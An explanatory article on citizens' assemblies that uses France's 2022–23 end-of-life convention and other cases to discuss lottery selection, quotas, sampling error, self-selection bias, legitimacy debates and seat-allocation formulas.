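# How citizens' assemblies choose members, allocate seats and decide questions of value

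## What a citizens' assembly is and the choices its organisers make

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen mostly by lottery, who spend several weekends or longer studying a public question and then recommend an answer to a government or parliament. *Citizens' Assemblies*, a briefing by Schmidt and Aitken for the Scottish Parliament, puts the usual size at 50 to 200 people. Members attend as individuals. Companies, charities and public bodies may send experts to speak to them but do not normally get seats. Governments have called assemblies on voting systems, abortion, climate policy and assisted dying, and have usually kept the final decision for themselves or left it to voters in a referendum.

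Political scientists call citizens' assemblies, along with several smaller or shorter formats, mini-publics. These are groups of ordinary people, chosen at least partly by lottery, who learn about a public question, discuss it and report a view. Choosing people for a public role by lottery is called sortition. Supporters hope that a small group with time and good information can work through a question that most voters have no chance to study, and that a lottery will bring in people who would never stand for office. The organisers write the question, decide which groups need seats, book the speakers and settle what counts as a result.

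### One assembly from start to finish

France's Citizens' Convention on the End of Life, which met from December 2022 to April 2023, is a well-documented example. Under the 2016 Claeys-Leonetti law, French doctors could keep some dying patients under deep sedation until death, but could not provide assisted suicide (the patient takes a lethal drug) or euthanasia (someone else gives it).

**Commission and question.** President Emmanuel Macron announced a national debate on 13 September 2022, the day France's national ethics committee found that an ethical form of assisted dying was possible. The prime minister asked the Conseil économique, social et environnemental (CESE), an advisory council of civil society organisations, to run a convention. Without mentioning assisted dying, she asked its members whether the framework for end-of-life support suited the situations people faced or needed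 changes (quoted in the members' final report, CESE 2023).

CESE put a committee of fourteen in charge of steering the convention. CESE's president, Thierry Beaudet, told deputies at a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 18* (2024) that the members were six CESE councillors, two researchers on citizen participation, a philosopher, two members of the ethics committee, a palliative care official and two people who had sat in an earlier convention. Four observers from other countries monitored the fairness of the debate.

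*The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volić, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Organisers invite a large random sample of residents, and those who volunteer form the pool. The organisers then hold a second lottery, with quotas, to draw the panel, the people who will serve, from the pool. A quota is a lower and an upper limit on how many panel members may have a given feature; on a panel of 100, organisers might require between 14 and 18 people under 30. They use quotas because older and more educated people accept invitations more often, so a plain draw from the volunteers would probably give a skewed panel. The aim is descriptive representation, a panel that resembles the population in features such as age, sex, education and region.

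As a side effect, quotas usually give pool members unequal chances of being chosen for the panel, known as their selection probabilities. If few young people volunteer, for example, each one who does is more likely to be needed to fill the quota.

The French organisers seem to have combined the invitation and the draw. CESE hired a polling company, Harris Interactive, to call randomly generated telephone numbers, 85 per cent of them mobile, and find 150 volunteers who together matched the country's population on six criteria: sex, age, type of urban or rural area, region, education and occupation (CESE, 2022). Beaudet told deputies that the aim was to reflect the diversity of French society, not to be statistically representative. But CESE noticed that the recruits included few very poor people, who often had no telephone, and the anti-poverty charity ATD Quart Monde found six more members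 living in severe poverty. Poverty was not one of the six criteria, so correcting the gap depended on someone noticing it and judging that it mattered. The panel grew to 185, and 184 stayed to the end.

**Learning and discussion.** Members met for nine sessions of three days each. They heard about sixty speakers for and against changing the law, including doctors, lawyers, philosophers, patients and religious representatives. Many did their own research between sessions or visited palliative care wards. This is long for a citizens' assembly. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recommends at least four full days in its good-practice principles.

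In most assemblies, members do much of their talking in small groups with a trained facilitator. Halfway through the French convention, members also formed groups by opinion. These ranged from people who wanted only the full application of the 2016 law to people who would open assisted dying to anyone of sound judgement, whatever their medical condition. Each group worked out its own case, and together they produced nineteen models of access, which the whole convention then voted on. Claire Thoury, who chaired the steering committee, told deputies that the committee had expected lasting disagreement from the start and had planned the work to separate the differences members could overcome from those they could not.

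A decision rule turns members' opinions into a decision of the assembly. For proposals on care, the convention used a supermajority, a required share of votes above one half. Of 105 proposals, 65 won more than 66 per cent and went into the report as common ground. On assisted dying, the members published how the vote split. According to the summary CESE (2023) issued on the closing day, 75.6 per cent of those voting favoured some form of assisted dying and 23.2 per cent opposed it. Supporters disagreed about the form. Offering patients a free choice between assisted suicide and euthanasia drew 39.9 per cent, and assisted suicide with euthanasia as an exception drew 28.2 per cent. The members reached no conclusion on access for minors. In the final vote, 92 per cent adopted the report, so most opponents of assisted dying must have voted for a document whose main recommendation they rejected.

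The assembly cost about 5.5 million euros, or some 30,000 euros per member. Most of the money went on travel, lodging, meals, contractors and payments to the members.

Macron met the members the next day and promised a bill by the end of the summer. A bill reached parliament in 2024, but Macron dissolved the lower house that year before it could pass. Deputies gave a later bill final approval in July 2026 by 291 votes to 241, according to KIRO 7's *France's National Assembly gives final approval to assisted-dying bill*. The Constitutional Council upheld the law in August, with three reservations about its interpretation. Under the law, patients take the drug themselves, and a doctor or nurse may give it only to those physically unable to do so. This is close to the model that 28.2 per cent of the convention backed, and further from the more popular option of letting patients choose either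 method.

It is hard to tell how much the convention influenced the law, because it agreed with Macron, the president who had called it. Marine Hamelet, a deputy of the right-wing Rassemblement National, complained at the 2024 hearing that Macron had said "we will do it" about euthanasia before the convention met. She added that forty members had told the newspaper *Le Figaro* that they felt manipulated. Olivier Falorni, the deputy who steered the bill, had been sceptical of the convention beforehand but later called it a possible model for democracy.

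### Juries, conferences and polls

Assemblies share their basic method with three other common formats. All four recruit a random or at least diverse group of people, present expert evidence, guide the discussion and report the outcome. They differ in size, duration and, above all, what they produce.

| Format | Usual size | Usual length | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 50 to 200 | Several weekends, often over months | Collective recommendations, usually after votes |
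| Citizens' jury | One to three dozen | Two to five days | A short set of recommendations on a narrower question |
| Consensus conference | Ten to 25 | Two preparatory weekends and a conference of three or four days | A document that members write together and try to agree on in full |
| Deliberative poll | One hundred to several hundred | One to three days | A survey of each person's opinions before and after discussion |

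The deliberative poll differs from the other formats because its participants never have to agree on anything. Researchers ask everyone the same questions twice and publish the totals. This is aggregation, which means combining many people's opinions into one result by a fixed method. An assembly also aggregates opinions whenever it votes, but its members first have to write the text they vote on, and they make many decisions in discussion before they vote.

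Organisers use names such as "citizens' assembly" and "citizens' jury" loosely, and the same subject can go to different formats. Jersey, a self-governing island in the English Channel, gave assisted dying to a citizens' jury of 23 people in 2021. Mehr Demokratie's *France legalises assisted dying following a citizens’ assembly* (2026) puts support among the jurors at 78.3 per cent, or 18 people, which is close to the figure for the French assembly.

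### From the Athenian lottery to standing councils

Athens filled most of its public offices and all of its large juries by lot. For the juries, officials used a kleroterion, a stone slab with rows of slots. They put each volunteer's name ticket in a slot, then released black and white balls one at a time from a tube. Each ball decided a whole row, with white accepting the volunteers in it and black dismissing them. Italian city republics later filled offices through a mix of lotteries and votes. Almost nobody proposed selection by lot when the American and French republics were founded in the eighteenth century, and for most of the next two hundred years it survived mainly in the trial jury.

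The modern revival began in the 1970s with two men working separately. In Germany, the sociologist Peter Dienel set up planning cells, groups of about 25 randomly chosen residents who worked on a local problem for several days. Often several cells worked on the same question in parallel. In the United States, Ned Crosby developed the citizens' jury. The Danish Board of Technology added the consensus conference in the 1980s. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political theorist Robert Dahl imagined a larger body, a "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand people drawn at random from the whole citizenry. It would work alongside legislatures, studying one issue for up to a year and then announcing its choice.

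In 2004, a citizens' assembly of 160 residents of British Columbia, Canada, spent most of the year considering the province's voting system and recommended a new one. Schmidt and Aitken report that the proposal won 57.7 per cent of the vote in a referendum and majorities in 77 of 79 districts. It failed because the government required 60 per cent of the vote. In Ireland, an assembly recommended repealing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters approved the repeal in 2018.

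The number of citizens' assemblies has risen sharply since 2010. In 2019 the small German-speaking region of East Belgium created what Flanigan and Volić call the first permanent citizens' council with standing power to set an agenda. One group drawn by lot picks the topics, and other groups, also drawn by lot, work on them. The best single figure for the present scale of assemblies comes from Panelot, a free website that runs the lottery for organisers, who used it to draw 1,071 assemblies in 2024 and 2025. The OECD's catalogue listed 733 for 1979 to 2023. The two counts are not strictly comparable, since a draw on the website could be for a small local panel or even a trial run, but they suggest that the published catalogues miss many assemblies.

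### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of the French convention's disagreements were factual, meaning that evidence could settle them, at least in principle. Members reported that 21 French *départements* had no palliative care unit, which anyone could check by counting. It is much harder to find out how often deep sedation fails to relieve suffering (one member was surprised that no statistics existed), but that is also a factual question.

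Other disagreements can remain even when members agree on the facts. Suppose two members accept that one in a hundred requests for assisted dying would come from a patient whose family had pressed for it. One member supports a law allowing assisted dying for the sake of the other 99 patients. The second holds that a state must not take part in even one such death. Neither has made a mistake that a better study would correct. They disagree over a contested value, meaning a matter on which informed people disagree about what is good or right, and not only about facts.

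Soline Castel, a member of the convention, described a case to deputies. A woman with Alzheimer's disease has asked to die once she no longer recognises her children. When that day comes, she is unaware of it and is not suffering. Castel asked whether a lethal dose would end the patient's pain or the family's, and distrusted advance directives for this reason. The final report from CESE records a debate among members over whether to take such directives into account. People who agree about every detail of the woman's condition can still disagree about whether her earlier wishes have authority over the person she has become.

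Real arguments usually mix the two kinds. Opponents of assisted dying warned that it would put pressure on disabled and dependent people. That is partly a forecast, and evidence from Belgium or Canada can inform it. But how sure a country should be before it permits something irreversible is a question of value, and two people who read the same Belgian figures can answer it differently. The convention's votes are consistent with this. After hearing the same speakers over 27 days, members widely agreed on better palliative care, while nearly a quarter still opposed assisted dying. Some of that quarter may have believed different experts, so we cannot tell from the votes alone how much of the split was about values.

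Someone can eventually show that an assembly got a fact wrong, but there is no such outside check on its answer to a question of value. The case for taking that answer seriously rests largely on who took part and on how the organisers collected and counted their opinions. These arrangements contain embedded value judgements, which are choices built into a procedure that favour some values or people over others, whether or not anyone states them. The 66 per cent bar is an example. It kept forty proposals out of the convention's common ground, quite possibly including some that most members supported. A committee that cared more about majority will than broad agreement could have set the bar at 50 per cent. The contestability of such a choice is the practical ability of affected people to challenge it and have it changed.

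Organisers of every assembly face four choices of this sort:

- who gets seats, as when CESE settled on six criteria and then added six people in severe poverty;
- how people are drawn, whether by calls to random telephone numbers or by a second lottery from a pool of volunteers;
- how members' values are recorded, for instance as a yes or no, as one of nineteen models or as a written argument;
- how the body decides, by a simple majority, a higher bar or a published split.

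## What it means for a small panel to represent the public

Organisers usually tell the public that a panel is representative, and much of its authority depends on that claim. The word covers at least three ideas:

- everyone in the population had an equal chance of ending up on the panel;
- the panel resembles the population, in features such as age and education or in opinions;
- the panel decides what the whole public would decide after the same evidence and discussion.

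A panel can meet any one of these standards without meeting the others. A fair lottery gives everyone an equal chance, but in a population split evenly between men and women, about one draw in twelve would give at least 26 of 40 seats to one sex. If a minister picked 40 people to match the census, the panel would closely resemble the public, but people would not have had an equal chance of being chosen. Forty retired engineers might reach the same decision as an informed public if nearly everyone agrees on the question once they know the facts. CESE aimed for resemblance in the French convention on the end of life, but people without a telephone had no equal chance of selection because its polling company could not call them.

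*The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) distinguishes input from output representativeness. Input representativeness is how closely members' opinions match the public's before the panel meets. Output representativeness is how closely the panel's decision matches what the population would have decided after a similar process. Nobody can observe output representativeness directly, because the whole population never goes through the process. Spada and Peixoto support mini-publics but think organisers should stop justifying them as representative.

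### How far a random sample can miss

If a share p of the public holds some opinion, about 95 per cent of random samples of n people will show a share within this distance of p:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Spada and Peixoto report that the median mini-public in the OECD's database had 40 members, and that three-quarters had fewer than 78. If 60 per cent of the public favours a policy, the margin of error for a random sample of 40 people is about 15 percentage points. So 95 per cent of samples would show support between 45 and 75 per cent, and in about one sample in eight, supporters would not have a majority.

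Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. A random sample the size of the French convention, with 184 members, would have a margin of about 7 points, and the thousand-member body Robert Dahl imagined would have one of about 3. How much the margin matters depends on the question. If 70 per cent of the public favours a policy, a sample of 40 will nearly always show a majority for it. But if the panel has to rank a city's three most urgent problems, small errors can change the list.

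Quotas help less than many organisers think. Suppose 80 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men favour the policy. Fixing the panel at 20 women and 20 men ensures that neither sex is over-represented by chance. But even with such a large gap between the sexes, this only reduces the margin of error from about 15 points to 14, because most of the disagreement is within each sex. Covering every combination of features also quickly becomes impossible as features are added. Spada and Peixoto take four features with five equal groups each, plus sex, and get 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 1,250 combinations, so a panel would need 1,250 members to seat one person of each kind.

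### The people who refuse

The formula also assumes that everyone the lottery picks will take part, but nearly everyone refuses. Among the 343 mini-publics with a usable figure in the OECD's database, Spada and Peixoto found a median acceptance rate of 4 per cent, and nine in ten had a rate below 11 per cent. These figures are rough because organisers count acceptance differently. For the UK's 2017 Citizens' Assembly on Brexit, 2,742 of the 5,000 people contacted expressed interest, but only 1,155 agreed to join the pool, so the rate could be 55 or 23 per cent depending on which group is counted. Some people who accept also drop out later. Germann, in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, notes that 3 per cent of those invited to Belgium's G1000 agreed to attend, and that only 70 per cent of those selected turned up.

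A low acceptance rate causes bias if people's reasons for refusing are connected with their opinions on the question, but not if they refuse at random. Suppose the public is evenly split on a policy, and 6 per cent of supporters accept the invitation but only 3 per cent of opponents. Supporters then make up two-thirds of the pool. If the same gap exists among young and old, and among graduates and non-graduates, the organisers can fill every quota exactly and still expect a panel that is two-thirds in favour. A larger panel would have the same bias, and its share of supporters would tend to be even closer to two-thirds.

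Quotas can correct for refusals only if willingness to volunteer is unrelated to opinion within each quota group. *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations*, a post on the blog Equality by Lot, calls that assumption absurd. That judgment is too sweeping, since the assumption may be roughly true for some questions, but two Austrian studies show cases where it does not hold.

The Good Council for Redistribution was a 2024 assembly of 50 people on wealth inequality. Marlene Engelhorn, an heiress and activist, set it up and gave the members 25 million euros to distribute. The organisers invited 10,000 randomly chosen residents and selected members who matched the population well on demographics. Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025), in *The Good Council*, surveyed the members, the volunteers who were not selected and a separate sample of the population. People willing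 to take part were more politically engaged than the general population and more in favour of redistribution. An assembly set up by an activist may well attract more sympathisers than one called by a government, so the gap could be smaller elsewhere.

The other study looked at a personality trait that no quota covered. In 2023 Austria's statistics office sent 14,999 invitations to one-day assemblies on the lessons of the pandemic. *Representative Personalities?* (Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, 2024) found that participants believed more strongly than the general population that their own actions determine what happens to them. The researchers had also randomised the wording of the letter, whose standard version asked for ideas and solutions. A version stressing that the organisers wanted to hear different views, including those of people seldom heard, drew more applicants and made the assemblies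 more representative on this trait.

Self-selection can also make a group seem to agree more than the public does. In *Participatory processes and their outcomes*, el-Wakil and Strebel (2022) examined 1,400 Swiss decisions on merging municipalities and attributed the larger majorities in open town assemblies mainly to opponents staying away. Those assemblies did not use lotteries, but opponents invited by lottery can also decline.

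Quotas are still useful. Lisbon's citizens' assembly had no stratified selection, and *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* found that its members more often had white-collar jobs and more formal education, much like elected politicians. Quotas for occupation and education would have corrected that, but quotas do not correct imbalances in characteristics the organisers did not measure.

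Other remedies also have limits. Survey researchers can give extra weight to answers from under-represented groups, but assembly members expect one vote each. Better pay and a real prospect of influence would probably persuade more people to come, though nobody knows how many. Compulsory service would go further, but Spada and Peixoto point out that American juries still tend to be whiter, older and more educated than the population, even though jury service is compulsory. The post on Equality by Lot proposes dropping quotas and publishing the refusals, along with the reasons people give. If 150 people were invited and a third accepted, the body would have 50 present members and 100 "absent members".

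Even a perfect sample would be only one of many panels the lottery could have drawn, and a persuasive member or an unlucky mix of personalities might lead it to conclusions the others would not have reached. Adding members to the same panel does not remove this risk. Spada and Peixoto say the way to get near output representativeness is to draw one large sample, divide it at random into several panels, run them separately and average the results. Peter Dienel's planning cells, which ran in parallel, used part of this approach. Averaging is simple for deliberative polls but much harder for assemblies, because each assembly writes its own proposals.

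### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont has an objection that better recruitment would not answer. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, grants for the sake of argument that a panel can start out as an accurate mirror of the population. She argues that it should still have no power to make binding decisions:

1. A law is democratically legitimate only if the people bound by it can come to accept it as their own, for reasons that others have given them.
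2. Before discussion, a well-drawn panel holds the same spread of opinions as the public.
3. The purpose of discussion is to change members' opinions, and it often changes them a great deal.
4. Afterwards the members' views may differ from the public's, so they can no longer claim to speak for people who have not deliberated.
5. On contested questions the members still disagree, though all have heard the same evidence. An outsider therefore cannot assume that the majority, and not the minority, decided as he or she would have done.
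6. So a binding decision requires outsiders to defer blindly, and people who defer blindly are not governing themselves.

*Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020) defines blind deference narrowly. People defer blindly when they have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have reached themselves with the relevant information. Choosing a candidate by tossing a coin is blind in this sense, but following the advice of a party that shares one's values is not, even for someone who knows nothing about the issue.

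In the French convention, nearly a quarter of those voting opposed assisted dying after 27 days of evidence. A French opponent who was not a member has good reason to think that he or she would have voted with them. The fact that the members were chosen by lottery gives that person little reason to accept the majority's answer.

A defender of binding panels could stop claiming that they mirror the public and argue instead that people should obey their decisions because the panels are better informed. Lafont replies that a panel of experts might then do better still, and that it becomes hard to explain why everyone else should keep the right to vote. She does accept advisory panels. A minority that wants the public to reconsider an issue could point out that a representative sample came to share its view, and the wider public would then continue the debate. The convention was advisory, so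 she could accept it as a contribution to that debate.

### Replies to Lafont

James Fishkin, the political scientist who developed the deliberative poll, replies that a government has to act on some version of public opinion, and that the informed version is the better guide. In his example, a 2011 Japanese deliberative poll, support for replacing the state pension with individual investment funds fell from 69 to 29 per cent after discussion. Fishkin says participants had realised that they would carry the investment risk themselves. Outsiders can learn that reason and judge it, so they need not defer blindly. He also asks whether anyone would rather convict on a jury's vote before the trial than on its vote afterwards.

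The pension example works well because discussion revealed a consequence that people had overlooked. It is less helpful for contested values, because an opponent of assisted dying may understand the majority's reasons and still reject them. Lafont adds that outsiders who check the reasons and find them convincing are now trusting their own judgement instead of the panel's.

In *Empowered Mini-Publics*, Lee (2024) disputes the claim that deliberation separates panel members from other citizens. People also change their minds after taking a class or joining a reading group, and nobody says they have stopped being ordinary citizens. Panel members soon go back to their jobs and have to live with what they decided. Selection by lot doesn't rule out accountability either. Athenian officials chosen by lot had to account for their conduct at the end of their term, and the popular assembly could remove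 them earlier. Lee also argues that any system of representation gives a few people the power to decide, so that power alone cannot disqualify a panel. Lafont would probably answer that voters can at least choose a representative who shares their values, whereas nobody chooses the majority on a panel.

Lafont's (2020) fifth step, however, seems too strong. If 75 per cent of a truly random panel reached some conclusion, a person who knew nothing about their own likely view should expect to agree with the majority about three times in four. Lafont accepts a similar argument from the political theorist Robert Goodin, that people who follow majority rule because they believe it will give them their way more often than any other rule are not deferring blindly. The statistical argument supports a proposal by Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren that people with no opinion on a referendum could vote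 as a mini-public recommends. Lafont worries that such votes might raise a proposal's share from 65 to 80 per cent and make its support look far broader than it is. The argument also requires a panel with good input representativeness, which low acceptance rates put in doubt, and it doesn't apply to people who already know where they stand.

### Inclusion and protection from capture

Spada and Peixoto prefer to defend mini-publics on grounds that a panel of 40 can meet. One is inclusion, by which they mean repairing a specific failure to reach people. An earlier planning process in Vancouver had failed to recruit renters, so the organisers of the 2014 Grandview-Woodland assembly made a point of including them, which they could justify without claiming that the panel spoke for the whole city.

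The other is non-domination, meaning that no organised minority can take over the process. In 2009 the White House invited Americans to submit questions for President Obama and vote on them. They cast about 3.6 million votes, and seven of the ten most popular questions on the budget were about legalising marijuana, apparently because of a campaign by the lobby group NORML. A lottery makes this much harder, because a lobby can urge its supporters to accept an invitation but cannot arrange for them to receive one.

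In *How representative is it really?*, an exchange with Spada and Peixoto, Kyle Redman, who designs and runs mini-publics, defended the usual claim that they are representative. Redman argued that random selection with quotas produces a more representative group than an open meeting, that an 80 per cent voting threshold makes up for some of the sampling error, and that better pay would bring in more people. In one proposal, Redman offered members 3,000 Australian dollars for eight weekend meetings. Redman conceded that panels are not "statistically representative" but would still call them broadly representative. Spada and Peixoto answered that the choice of whom to recruit is political and needs a political defence. Their 2025 article adds that comparisons with open meetings are often unfair, because organisers of mini-publics spend much more on recruitment. The only study they know of that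 compared two similar processes found little difference in inclusiveness.

Non-domination is a more modest claim than representativeness and easier to defend, but it mainly explains why a lobby should not control a panel. It gives outsiders little reason to accept the panel's answer to a question of value, and it does not stop organisers from choosing one-sided speakers.

### How people react to an unbalanced panel

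The public may care about resemblance, whatever theorists decide. Germann tested this in a late 2022 online survey of 1,308 adults in Ireland. Respondents read about a proposal to pay every adult 200 euros a week, funded by higher taxes and cuts to most other benefits, and said whether they supported it. Germann then described to each respondent an imaginary decision that went against their view, because people who get what they want tend to call almost any procedure fair.

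Each respondent read one of six versions, assigned at random. In one, parliament decided alone. In the other five, parliament followed a mini-public's recommendation. One of these mini-publics closely mirrored the population. In the other four, either university graduates or people who had started out on the other side of the issue were overrepresented by 5 or 20 percentage points. Respondents then rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision.

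| Mini-public | Change in perceived fairness | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Closely mirrors the population | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| 5 points too many graduates | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| 5 points too many from the other side | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| 20 points too many graduates | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| 20 points too many from the other side | −0.01 | −0.01 |

*Changes are relative to parliament deciding alone.*

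A gain of 0.17 is about 60 per cent of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread, so a representative panel made a large difference. An imbalance of 5 points removed roughly half of the gain, and a 5-point surplus of graduates removed about 70 per cent of the gain in acceptance. A 20-point surplus of opponents eliminated the gain, while a 20-point surplus of graduates did not reduce it significantly more than a 5-point one. Respondents with degrees disliked a surplus of graduates as much as other respondents did.

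On a panel of 40, 5 percentage points is two people. A random sample would be off by at least that much, in either direction, more than half the time, so respondents were penalising panels for ordinary sampling error. This complicates Spada and Peixoto's proposal, because people who care this much about resemblance may not be satisfied with inclusion or protection from lobbies. However, Germann did not test a panel defended on those grounds.

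Germann's scenario was imaginary and gave respondents exact figures that the public rarely sees. Ireland's 2016–18 assembly over-represented the middle and upper classes, but according to Germann the Irish media have hardly discussed this. People may trust assemblies partly because they have never seen such figures.

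## How many seats each group gets

Organisers who want a panel to resemble the public first choose which features the two should share, such as age or region, and divide each feature into categories. They then set a target number of seats for each category, for example 6 of 40 seats for people under 30. They also decide how far the panel may miss each target, perhaps by one seat in either direction, which sets the quota's lower and upper limits.

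### Choosing the features

Most organisers use sex, age, region and education, partly because volunteers can easily report them and the census gives their shares. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 1,151 people in the UK described themselves, then repeatedly chose which of two invented assembly members would represent them better. To find out what mattered to respondents, the researchers randomly varied seven background features, along with the invented member's political party or level of concern about climate change.

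When respondents voted on invented assembly members, party mattered most for a general assembly, and climate concern for an assembly on climate. Age and region generally came next, while disability and living in an urban or rural area mattered little. Young people cared most about age. For the general assembly, respondents aged 16 to 29 were about 21 percentage points less likely to vote for a member from another age group.

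These answers cannot settle which features to use, because respondents were judging who would represent them personally. A quota for disabled people has a different purpose, to ensure that the assembly includes disabled people. One respondent made a similar point, seeing no need to consider ethnicity, gender or disability except to ensure that those groups were represented.

If organisers set no quota for a feature, quotas on other features may do little to balance it. Kalayci and colleagues drew panels of 40 from their pool of respondents by several methods. On average, nearly four members of a purely random panel would have had to be replaced to match the pool's spread of climate concern. Quotas on all seven background features did not lower that number, and adding party quotas barely did, even though party and climate concern were correlated. A quota on climate concern cut it to between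 one and two. Quotas on opinions raise problems of their own, but income or housing could also go unbalanced if organisers set no quota for them.

### Setting the targets

Suppose an assembly of 40 people covers a city of 900,000 and an island of 100,000. Four common principles give very different results.

| Principle | City seats | Island seats | Island seats per resident, relative to the city |
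|---|---|---|---|
| Population share | 36 | 4 | Equal |
| Equal seats per territory | 20 | 20 | 9 times |
| Extra seats for small groups (here, in proportion to the square root of population) | 30 | 10 | 3 times |
| Reserved seats (here, six for the island) | 34 | 6 | 1.6 times |

Allocating seats by population treats every resident alike. Organisers who want to treat every community alike can instead give each territory the same number of seats, as the United States Senate does. Giving a small territory extra seats is a compromise between the two. Organisers can also give a group extra seats because the decision affects it more. If the assembly were considering whether to close the island's hospital, four islanders out of 40 members might seem too few.

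Reserved seats are set aside for a group regardless of how many the other rules would give it. They can help a group whose share of the population rounds down to zero seats, or one with a special claim, such as an Indigenous people.

*Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) considers how groups too small for a seat on every panel of a permanent assembly could be represented over several panels instead. If two such groups compete for one seat, one could have it this year and the other next year. This would be possible in East Belgium, where the citizens' council keeps drawing new panels, but not in an assembly that meets once.

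### Rounding to whole seats

A group's share of the population rarely works out to a whole number of seats. In a 40-seat assembly, five groups with 46, 31, 15, 6.5 and 1.5 per cent of the population would proportionally get 18.4, 12.4, 6, 2.6 and 0.6 seats.

The method of largest remainders first gives each group the whole-number part of its exact entitlement, which fills 38 seats here. The two seats left over go to the groups with the largest fractions, so the two smallest groups, each with a fraction of 0.6, get one each.

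The D'Hondt method, which many countries use to share parliamentary seats among parties, divides each group's percentage by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the 40 seats to the 40 largest results. The 40th largest is 2.38, which is the second group's 31 divided by 13, so that group gets the last seat. The smallest group's largest result is 1.5, so it gets no seats. It would need a panel of about 65 members to win one.

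| Share of population | Exact entitlement | Largest remainders | D'Hondt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 18.4 | 18 | 19 |
| 31% | 12.4 | 12 | 13 |
| 15% | 6.0 | 6 | 6 |
| 6.5% | 2.6 | 3 | 2 |
| 1.5% | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

Whether the smallest group gets a seat can depend on the formula. Parliaments can defend D'Hondt as a way to discourage splinter parties, but that reason makes little sense for ethnic minorities or age groups, which cannot merge to win more seats.

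One flaw of largest remainders is that a group can lose a seat when the panel grows. If the organisers add a 41st seat, the entitlements become 18.86, 12.71, 6.15, 2.67 and 0.62. The three leftover seats go to the groups with fractions of 0.86, 0.71 and 0.67, so the smallest group loses its only member. This is called the Alabama paradox, after a calculation following the 1880 census in which Alabama would have lost a seat if the US House of Representatives had grown from 299 members to 300.

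How far a panel may deviate from its seat targets can matter as much as the formula that sets them. In their simulated panels, Kalayci and colleagues set targets by largest remainders and allowed each group one seat more or fewer. Here, that would give the largest group 17 to 19 seats and the smallest zero to two, so the panel could meet every quota without including anyone from the smallest group. Organisers who want to guarantee that group a seat have to set its lower limit at one.

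### Combinations that quotas miss

*Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that separate quotas for women and for young people do not guarantee seats for young women. Likewise, quotas for age and education do not guarantee seats for young people without degrees. Suppose a quarter of the population is under 30, 60 per cent has no degree, and 15 per cent is under 30 with no degree. The quotas for a panel of 40 would be 10 people under 30 and 24 without degrees. A panel of 10 young graduates, 6 older graduates and 24 older people without degrees meets both quotas exactly, but it has no young people without degrees, whose share of the population would give them 6 seats.

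A lottery is unlikely to produce such an extreme panel, but milder versions are quite likely because graduates volunteer more readily. A panel of ordinary size is too small for a quota for every combination, as Spada and Peixoto's 1,250 combinations showed. Organisers often don't even know how large the combined groups are, according to *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026). *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) describes a partial solution in which organisers set quotas for a few chosen combinations, such as gender with race, and separate quotas for features like income, but someone then has to decide which combinations matter most.

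### Equal districts in British Columbia

British Columbia's 2004 Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform gave each of the province's 79 electoral districts two seats, one for a man and one for a woman. The assembly's *Making Every Vote Count* (2004) describes how staff filled them. The province's election agency drew 100 women and 100 men from the voters' list in each district, in proportion to the size of five age bands. Rounding left many of these lists with 99 or 101 names. The agreed fix was to add a name to the smallest age band or remove one from the largest, which slightly favoured smaller age bands.

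Too few people replied in many districts, so staff sent more letters, bringing the total to 23,034. About 7 per cent of recipients, 1,715 people, expressed interest. Staff invited 1,441 of them to local meetings, where 964 came and 50 withdrew after hearing what the work involved. Staff then put the remaining names in envelopes marked only with sex and district, and drew one man and one woman for each district. In some districts, as few as two people of one sex had come to the meetings.

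The principle was that every community should have an equal say. That suited the question, since a new voting system can change how closely a place is tied to its representative. The Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform (2003) put the overall chance of selection at one in 13,492, but the chance varied widely between districts because their populations differed. North Coast had 19,270 adults and Vancouver-Burrard had 50,240, so an adult in North Coast had about 2.6 times as much representation.

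A more serious objection is that the district rule let staff control only the balance between men and women. Staff balanced the invitations by age as far as they could, but because they had to draw one man and one woman per district, they could not enforce an age quota in the final draw. People aged 56 to 70 made up 17 per cent of adults but got 28 per cent of the seats, while those aged 71 and over made up 14 per cent and got 6 per cent.

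The draw also appeared to have chosen no Indigenous members. Staff contacted everyone selected and found one person who had legal Indian status through marriage and another who had recently discovered Métis ancestry. The chair thought this was not enough, and the provincial cabinet approved two more seats. Staff wrote to everyone who had attended a meeting without being chosen. They identified those with Indigenous ancestry who belonged to a band or Métis association or were active in Indigenous organisations. They then drew one man and one woman from this group, which brought the assembly to 160 members plus the chair.

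Indigenous people made up about 4 per cent of the province, so a proportional share would have been six or seven seats. A random draw of 158 people would include no Indigenous people only about once in 600 tries, so the problem probably lay mostly in who volunteered and who came to the meetings. The two added seats ensured that Indigenous people were present, but not in proportion to their numbers.

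### Politicians in the Irish Convention

Ireland's Constitutional Convention of 2012–14 had 66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. It considered ten topics, including same-sex marriage, the voting age and the electoral system. *The effects of mixed membership in a deliberative forum* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2019) describes how the politicians got their places. The government invited parties from both parts of the island, and 29 seats went to members of the Irish parliament in proportion to party strength there. Each party chose its own representatives. Fine Gael's whip picked from members who volunteered, while Labour's parliamentarians voted.

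Allocating seats by population share would have given politicians none. Supporters of including them argue that those who must act on a recommendation should help to shape it. British Columbia's assembly excluded politicians, and the main parties stayed silent when its proposal went to a referendum. Critics of the Irish plan expected politicians to take over. The commentator Noel Whelan called it "one part Oireachtas committee and two parts focus group" (the Oireachtas is the Irish parliament).

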